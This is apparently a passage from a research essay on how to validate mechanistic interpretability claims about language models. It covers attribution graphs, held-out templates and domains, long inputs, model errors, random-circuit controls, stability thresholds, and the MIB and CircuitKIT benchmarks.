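That method produces an attribution graph, introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method replaces parts of the model with a large dictionary of features, then graphs how the active features influence one another and the next token. One example prompt is the name of a fictional organisation followed by the start of its acronym. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with prompts such as the nine-word "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

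The number of feature pairs grows roughly with the square of prompt length. With about 100 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has 2,000 active features and up to 2 million pairs, while a 2,000-token prompt has 200,000 features and up to 20 billion pairs. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the features, but people still have to interpret the rest. According to Anthropic, this takes a few hours "even on prompts with only tens of words", and interpreting prompts with thousands of words will require better methods.

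Longer prompts may also reveal a flaw that testing on more prompts wouldn't fix. The graphs take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after "Aunt". The graph attributes the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. In a long document, finding the right passage may be most of the task. According to a joint review of the method, whose opening section is by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers have since proposed an extension that covers attention.

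Lindsey and colleagues also report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples highlight the successes. They present these as existence proofs, which short prompts can support. According to the joint review, each graph describes a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. By the time of that review, several groups had replicated the method, mostly on small models. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* later introduced a tool for automating the analysis. The tool was also limited to short factual prompts, and the paper makes no claim about long chains of reasoning.

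In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024), Lu, Gao and colleagues trained and tested linear probes on prompts containing 30 documents or 100 pairs of random codes, with the answer in only one document or pair. With the codes, probes at the best layer located the right pair almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly. Information in the middle of the prompt became readable only in later layers, so a layer chosen using prompts with the answer at the start could be the wrong one when the answer is elsewhere. The probes were trained on long prompts, so their success doesn't show that probes trained on short prompts would work on long ones.

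The other study, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), comes closer to testing a circuit tool. It takes cases from realistic benchmarks, including some with long inputs, where a model chose a wrong token. It then traces the logit difference between that token and a correct one back to the input and to internal activations. The method was informative for some failures but not others.

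## Designing a validation set that supports the claim

Realistic benchmarks contain many of the long and varied inputs that templates leave out, but a validation set made of whatever cases a benchmark happens to include is still chosen for convenience. It is better for researchers to decide first which inputs the claim covers, then sample those inputs, and not look at the sample until they have finished choosing the circuit, feature or probe.

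### Writing down the claim and its population

Suppose researchers have found a circuit in an open language model that seems to determine which of two people the model names as the recipient of something. The claim "This circuit handles indirect objects" is too vague to test. A testable version is that the circuit predicts the same name as the full model at least 85% of the time, in English documents of up to 10,000 tokens where the next word is the name of one of two people already mentioned.

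The claim also has to specify the ablation and the score. The first step in Asiaee's reporting checklist is to state the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and the score being averaged. In Asiaee's digit experiments, three ways of scoring agreement gave similar results as long as each unit had at most a 20% chance of replacement. At 50%, counting matching predictions gave a fidelity of 67%, while a score based on the KL divergence gave 58%.

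Méloux and colleagues also recommend varying the search settings and disclosing when a mechanism appears under only some of them. In one of their comparisons, two versions of EAP-IG found greater-than circuits in Llama Instruct that disagreed with the model on 19% and 20% of prompts. The circuits matched the model about equally well, but their overlap was only 0.086. Such a result would contradict a claim that one particular set of connections produces the behavior, but the claim in the example could still hold because it concerns only which name the circuit picks.

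### Splitting before the search

Examples with a common source should stay on the same side of the split. For generated prompts the source is the template, and for natural text it is the publisher, author or code repository. Setting aside a random half of the prompts from 15 templates would test only new names in familiar sentences.

Mueller and colleagues split IOI this way in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). They divided 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into four non-overlapping groups. One group is used for finding circuits, one for tuning, one for a public test set and one for a private test set. A circuit therefore can't score well just because it fits the templates or names used to find it.

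This removes the leak, but there are still too few templates. If the four groups are equal in size, each set of 1,000 test prompts comes from about 11 templates. At an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.2, those prompts give about as much information as 50 independent ones.

In the running example, the researchers could search and tune on news, fiction, emails and encyclopedia articles. The final set would contain texts from those four domains, by other publishers and authors, plus texts from four domains they never used: court judgments, sports reports, film dialogue and customer-service chats. Comparing results on the familiar and new domains would show how much the score depends on familiar kinds of text.

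### Sampling lengths and errors on purpose

A random sample of documents may contain few long ones and few model errors. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe can do well on short attacks and miss 88% of long ones, so the design should treat length as a separate variable. The researchers in the example could use three length bands of roughly 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Combined with eight domains, these give 24 cells.

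Model errors are harder to plan for because researchers can't identify them until they run the model. Zhang and colleagues left out two MIB tasks because the test data contained only seven model errors on one and five on the other. If a circuit reproduced three of five errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the share it reproduces would run from 23% to 88%.

Finding more errors takes fairly little compute, since each document needs one ordinary run of the model and no ablation. Suppose the model picks the wrong name in 5% of documents. A set of 2,400 documents then contains about 120 errors, and if the circuit reproduces half of them, the margin of error is ±9 points. Screening another 5,600 documents would add about 280 errors and reduce the margin to ±5 points.

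Researchers who oversample errors must correct for it in any overall figure. Zhang and colleagues' IOI sample contains all of GPT-2's errors but only about a tenth of its correct answers. Pooling the sample would give the manual circuit 92.7% agreement under mean ablation, while weighting each group by its true share gives 98.8%. Researchers also need to score the two groups separately, because neither figure shows how few errors the circuit reproduces.

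Zhang and colleagues recommend grouping the prompts by the full model's answers before scoring any circuit, and using the same groups for every circuit, size and ablation. On tasks with more than two possible answers, they suggest reporting how often the circuit makes a different mistake from the model's, since this is a different failure from giving the right answer when the model is wrong.

### Fixing the size from the precision needed

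With 100 independent documents in each of the 24 cells, the design needs 2,400 documents. If agreement is about 90%, the usual 95% margins are:

| What the score covers | Documents | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One domain at one length | 100 | ±5.9 |
| One domain at all lengths | 300 | ±3.4 |
| One length in all domains | 800 | ±2.1 |
| The four familiar or the four new domains | 1,200 | ±1.7 |
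| All documents | 2,400 | ±1.2 |

An observed 90% clearly supports the claim of at least 85% for all documents together or for one length. It doesn't clearly support the claim for a single cell, because the Wilson interval for 90 successes out of 100 is 82.6% to 94.5%.

The margins are valid only if the documents are independent, so ten decisions from one novel can't count as ten documents. If the 100 documents in a cell came from ten sources, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the margin would grow from ±5.9 to ±8.1 points.

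Readers will look for the worst cell, and chance alone makes some cells look bad. Even if true agreement were 90% everywhere, the lowest of 24 scores would average about 84%. To make a claim about all the cells at once, researchers can divide the permitted 5% risk of error by 24, which widens the margin for each cell to ±9.2 points.

The overall figure also depends on how common each kind of document is. If 80% of the target population is short, 15% medium and 5% long, the cells need to be weighted to match, and the overall margin grows to ±1.7 points. The margin is also larger if the claim extends beyond the eight domains in the set. Suppose these domains were drawn at random from a larger population, and true agreement varied between domains with a standard deviation of 5 points. With equal weight on each length, the margin for the average over all domains would be about ±4.4 points, mostly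 because the set has only eight domains.

### Where to cut when long inputs cost too much

Running the full design once takes about 8.9 million tokens, and the 800 long documents account for 90% of them. Dropping these documents would save the most tokens, but the set would then provide no evidence about long documents.

A better design keeps all eight domains and reduces the long documents from 100 to 25 in each. The total falls to 2.9 million tokens, a third of the original. The margin of error is then ±4.2 points for long documents as a group but about ±12 for those in a single domain, so the researchers should not make claims about long documents in individual domains. They could instead test 100 long documents in each of two domains with the same number of tokens, but they would miss a failure in any of the other six.

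If even 200 long documents are too many, the claim should shrink to the lengths that the researchers can test.

### Scoring once, against controls

Before opening the final set, the researchers write down the circuit, the ablation, the score and the cells. They then score the circuit once and publish the result and interval for every cell, including those where the circuit scores badly. Testing a revised circuit requires fresh documents, so it helps to collect extra ones at the start. According to Asiaee's checklist, researchers who scan many components without correcting for it should at least label their intervals as optimistic.

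A score of 90% also needs a baseline. For circuits, the simplest is a random circuit of the same size. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) include this control in CircuitKIT, a software library for finding circuits, testing them and using them to modify models. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, they report a perfect patching score for an IOI circuit in Gemma-2, but the circuit did only 1.2 times as well as a random one of equal size. In Llama-3.2-1B, a circuit with the same perfect score did 7.2 times as well as random. These circuits keep about 70% of the model's components, so a random selection can also perform well.

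Controls are just as useful when researchers apply a circuit to a practical task. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on yes-or-no questions, changing only the 30% of parameters that a circuit search rated most important. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 69.7% with the best search method, but training a random 30% gave 66.7%. Across 16 combinations of model and selection method, the average advantage over random selection was −0.001.

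The control for an SAE is an untrained SAE of the same size, and the control for a probe is a probe trained the same way on a model with random weights. A random circuit controls only for size, so testing a pruned circuit also requires running the full search on a nonsense task or a randomised network.

### What existing proposals cover

Five recent proposals each supply part of this procedure:

| Proposal | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
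|---|---|---|
| MIB (Mueller and colleagues) | Shared tasks and models, private test data, random circuits, scores at ten circuit sizes | Long documents, and confidence intervals for its main scores |
| Stability reporting (Méloux and colleagues) | Overlap between circuits over at least 100 resamples, and sweeps of settings | New domains, and whether different circuits do the same job |
| Certified Interventional Fidelity (Asiaee) | A declared population, valid intervals under repeated checking, correction for selection | How to collect a representative sample, and whether the score measures the right thing |
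| Error-stratified curves (Zhang and colleagues) | Separate agreement on the model's correct and wrong answers, at several circuit sizes | Domains and lengths |
| CircuitKIT (Seth and colleagues) | Six diagnostics, random baselines, tools for researchers' own data | Confidence intervals for circuit scores, and more than three resamples in its published stability tests |

MIB comes closest to a shared validation set. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, and both simple and school science multiple-choice questions, in four language models and one small network with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues included the multiple-choice tasks because interpretability researchers had rarely studied them. A second track tests methods for locating a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer. This track excludes every example the model gets wrong, so its results apply only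 to examples the model gets right.

The test sets range from 50 to 1,188 items. The simple multiple-choice set has 50, so a score of 90% on it has a Wilson interval from 79% to 96%.

The main circuit score in MIB measures how far faithfulness f is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here C_k is a circuit with a fraction k of the model's connections, and 0 is a perfect score. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes and join the points with straight lines. The two largest sizes are 50% and 100%, so a method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model scores 0.75. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, and the best method on each task scored between 0.00 and 0.18. A method called information flow routes scored 0.83 on IOI in Llama-3.1, and readers can tell how bad that is only because random circuits were also tested and did better,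 at 0.74.

The formula gives little weight to small circuits, which are usually the ones researchers want to explain. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with fewer than 10% of the connections and everything with 10% or more would still score about 0.08. The score at each size is more informative for a claim about a small circuit, which is why Zhang and colleagues plot agreement against size.

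### The 0.8 stability threshold

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. If the overlap is lower, they suggest warning readers that the structure may be unreliable. They call the threshold tentative and say that a principled one needs wider discussion. Their own circuits averaged 0.561, so a typical circuit from their study would need the warning.

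The threshold is stricter for smaller circuits. Two circuits with three connections each must be identical to pass, while two with ten each can differ in one connection (a score of 0.82) but not in two (0.67).

Large circuits can reach an overlap of 0.8 more easily because they overlap more by chance. Seth and colleagues report an overlap of 0.83 for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, using EAP-IG. Méloux and colleagues found 0.39 for the same task, model and family of methods. But Seth and colleagues selected whole heads and layers instead of connections, and kept 371 of 528. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54. On a scale where chance overlap is 0 and identical circuits score 1, their 0.83 becomes 0.64. Their figure also comes from only three resamples, which give three pairs to compare, while 100 resamples give 4,950.

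The threshold is useful for claims about which connections matter. Claims about what the model does require testing whether the circuits work on one another's prompts instead, because circuits can pass that test even when they fail the threshold, as the Pythia copying circuits did.

### Which recommendations have evidence behind them

The steps in the procedure differ in how well supported they are:

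| Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|
| Hold out whole templates or kinds of sentence | Measured: truth probes that were nearly perfect on new plain statements ranked negated ones backwards |
| Include long inputs | Measured for probes, with little evidence yet for circuits and features |
| Score the model's errors separately | Measured on IOI, docstring and several MIB tasks |
| Repeat feature scores with new examples | Measured in two language models |
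| Include random controls | Measured: random selections sometimes do about as well as chosen ones |
| Set the number of documents, and correct for many cells | Statistical reasoning, given assumptions about independence and spread |
| Use fresh examples after selection | Statistical reasoning, plus measured inflation in other fields |
| 95% confidence, 90% fidelity, 0.8 overlap, 100 resamples | Convention |
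| Eight domains, three lengths, 100 documents per cell | Convention, to adapt to each claim |

The evidence supports the separate steps more strongly than the whole procedure. To show that the procedure works, researchers would have to follow claims over several years and compare how often validated and unvalidated ones hold up. The five proposals don't include such a comparison.

In CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues used ten different methods to choose which 30% of Llama-3.2-3B to remove. Methods with higher patching scores tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This result covers one model and one task, and they warn against treating it as a general estimate. But it is a reason to test a circuit in its intended use instead of assuming that a good faithfulness score will carry over.

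### Cost and missing ground truth

The most obvious objection is the compute required, and for long documents it is a serious one. For shorter inputs, scoring a circuit takes much less compute than searching for one. Each document in the example takes three runs (the full model on the original, the full model on an altered copy, and the circuit), for a total of 7,200 runs, while an exact search of GPT-2 small takes millions.

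Stability checks take longer because they repeat the search. In CircuitKIT, finding an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and running two diagnostics took 87 seconds with EAP-IG and 3,322 seconds with ACDC. A hundred repeats would take about 2.4 hours with EAP-IG and 92 hours with ACDC. It is reasonable to expect that many repeats from users of fast methods, and to accept fewer repeats with a wider margin from users of slow ones.

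Collecting suitable documents is the harder part. Researchers can publish their documents and the corresponding cells so that the next group studying the same behaviour only has to add a fresh final set.

A deeper objection is that nobody knows the true mechanism, so even a perfect validation set measures an explanation's agreement with the model, not its correctness. Asiaee accepts this limit and distinguishes estimating a quantity precisely from establishing whether that quantity captures the causal structure. In CircuitKIT's results, for example, the CD-T method found an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small that scored 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on ablation, but none of its 15 highest-ranked components was among the 15 heads that the researchers took from the published IOI circuit.

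Validation can still refute an explanation, because a circuit whose output differs from the model's on half of the sports reports does not explain how the model handles them. Researchers can also test their search methods on networks whose circuit they know. MIB includes one such network and measures how well each method ranks true connections above false ones, where 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. Exact patching of each connection scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that one cause may be that they used fewer examples for exact patching because it is so slow. Another possible cause is that testing one connection at a time can miss effects that appear only when several are ablated together. Failure on such a network is a strong reason to doubt a method, but success is only limited evidence that the method works on ordinary models, since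 the network may be much simpler.

### Natural text without matched pairs

Many circuit methods need pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect, but natural documents seldom come in such pairs. For the simple colour questions in MIB, Mueller and colleagues could change the object or the colour in the prompt. The science questions have no common template, so the researchers changed only the order and labels of the answers.

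Researchers can often make a pair by editing a real document. In the example, they would replace a repeated name with a third name that has the same number of tokens. CircuitKIT automates several such edits, including swapping one named person or place for another, and discards pairs whose lengths differ.

Discarding pairs is a form of selection. In a test on refusals of harmful requests, Seth and colleagues kept 265 of 334 examples. If the other 69 were unusual, the result would not cover them, so researchers should compare the discarded examples with the ones they kept. CircuitKIT also includes two methods that don't need pairs, and one of these could use all 334 examples. Seth and colleagues say there may be nothing for automatic edits to change in prompts for chat models or in safety data, and they recommend that users write their own pairs in such cases.

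The refusal example also shows that the choice of ablation matters even on custom data. Under patching, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros, it favoured complying with harmful requests even more than the full model favours complying with harmless ones.

Templates can stay in the design as one more group of prompts, scored separately from the edited documents.

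### When the benchmark becomes the target

Once a validation set is well known, researchers will improve their methods until the methods do well on it. Mueller and colleagues keep one test set private for this reason and run submitted circuits on it themselves. This stops researchers from fitting the individual test items, but researchers can still adapt their methods to the tasks. A method could become excellent at IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions but remain poor at everything else.

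Mueller and colleagues plan to keep extending the benchmark, which helps only if new tasks arrive faster than researchers adapt their methods to the old ones. For a particular claim, a better safeguard is to have someone outside the project choose one of the final domains after the researchers have fixed the circuit. This requires no permanent private set, and the researchers can't prepare for a domain they don't know about.

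### Lighter requirements for exploration

Strict requirements could also stop useful work from starting. Researchers often notice a mechanism on a handful of prompts, and they shouldn't need 2,400 documents to report that ablating three heads changes an answer. Setting standards too early could even favour familiar tasks, because those already have large test sets.

The requirements should depend on the claim. For an existence claim, researchers need only publish the model and the exact prompts, compare the ablation with random ablations of the same size, and report how many components and prompts they tried before finding the effect. They should limit their conclusion to those prompts. A comparative claim needs a paired test on shared examples. Only a claim about typical behaviour needs the full design, and the researchers who make that claim may not be the ones who found the mechanism.

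A small pilot of 80 short documents, ten from each of the eight domains, can help researchers decide whether the larger study is worthwhile. If the circuit agrees with the model half the time in some domain, there is a 95% chance that the pilot will show at least three disagreements there. In a domain with 90% agreement, the chance is 7%. Even if all eight domains have 90% agreement, there is a 44% chance that at least one will show three or more disagreements, so that result is a reason to collect more documents from the domain before drawing a conclusion.
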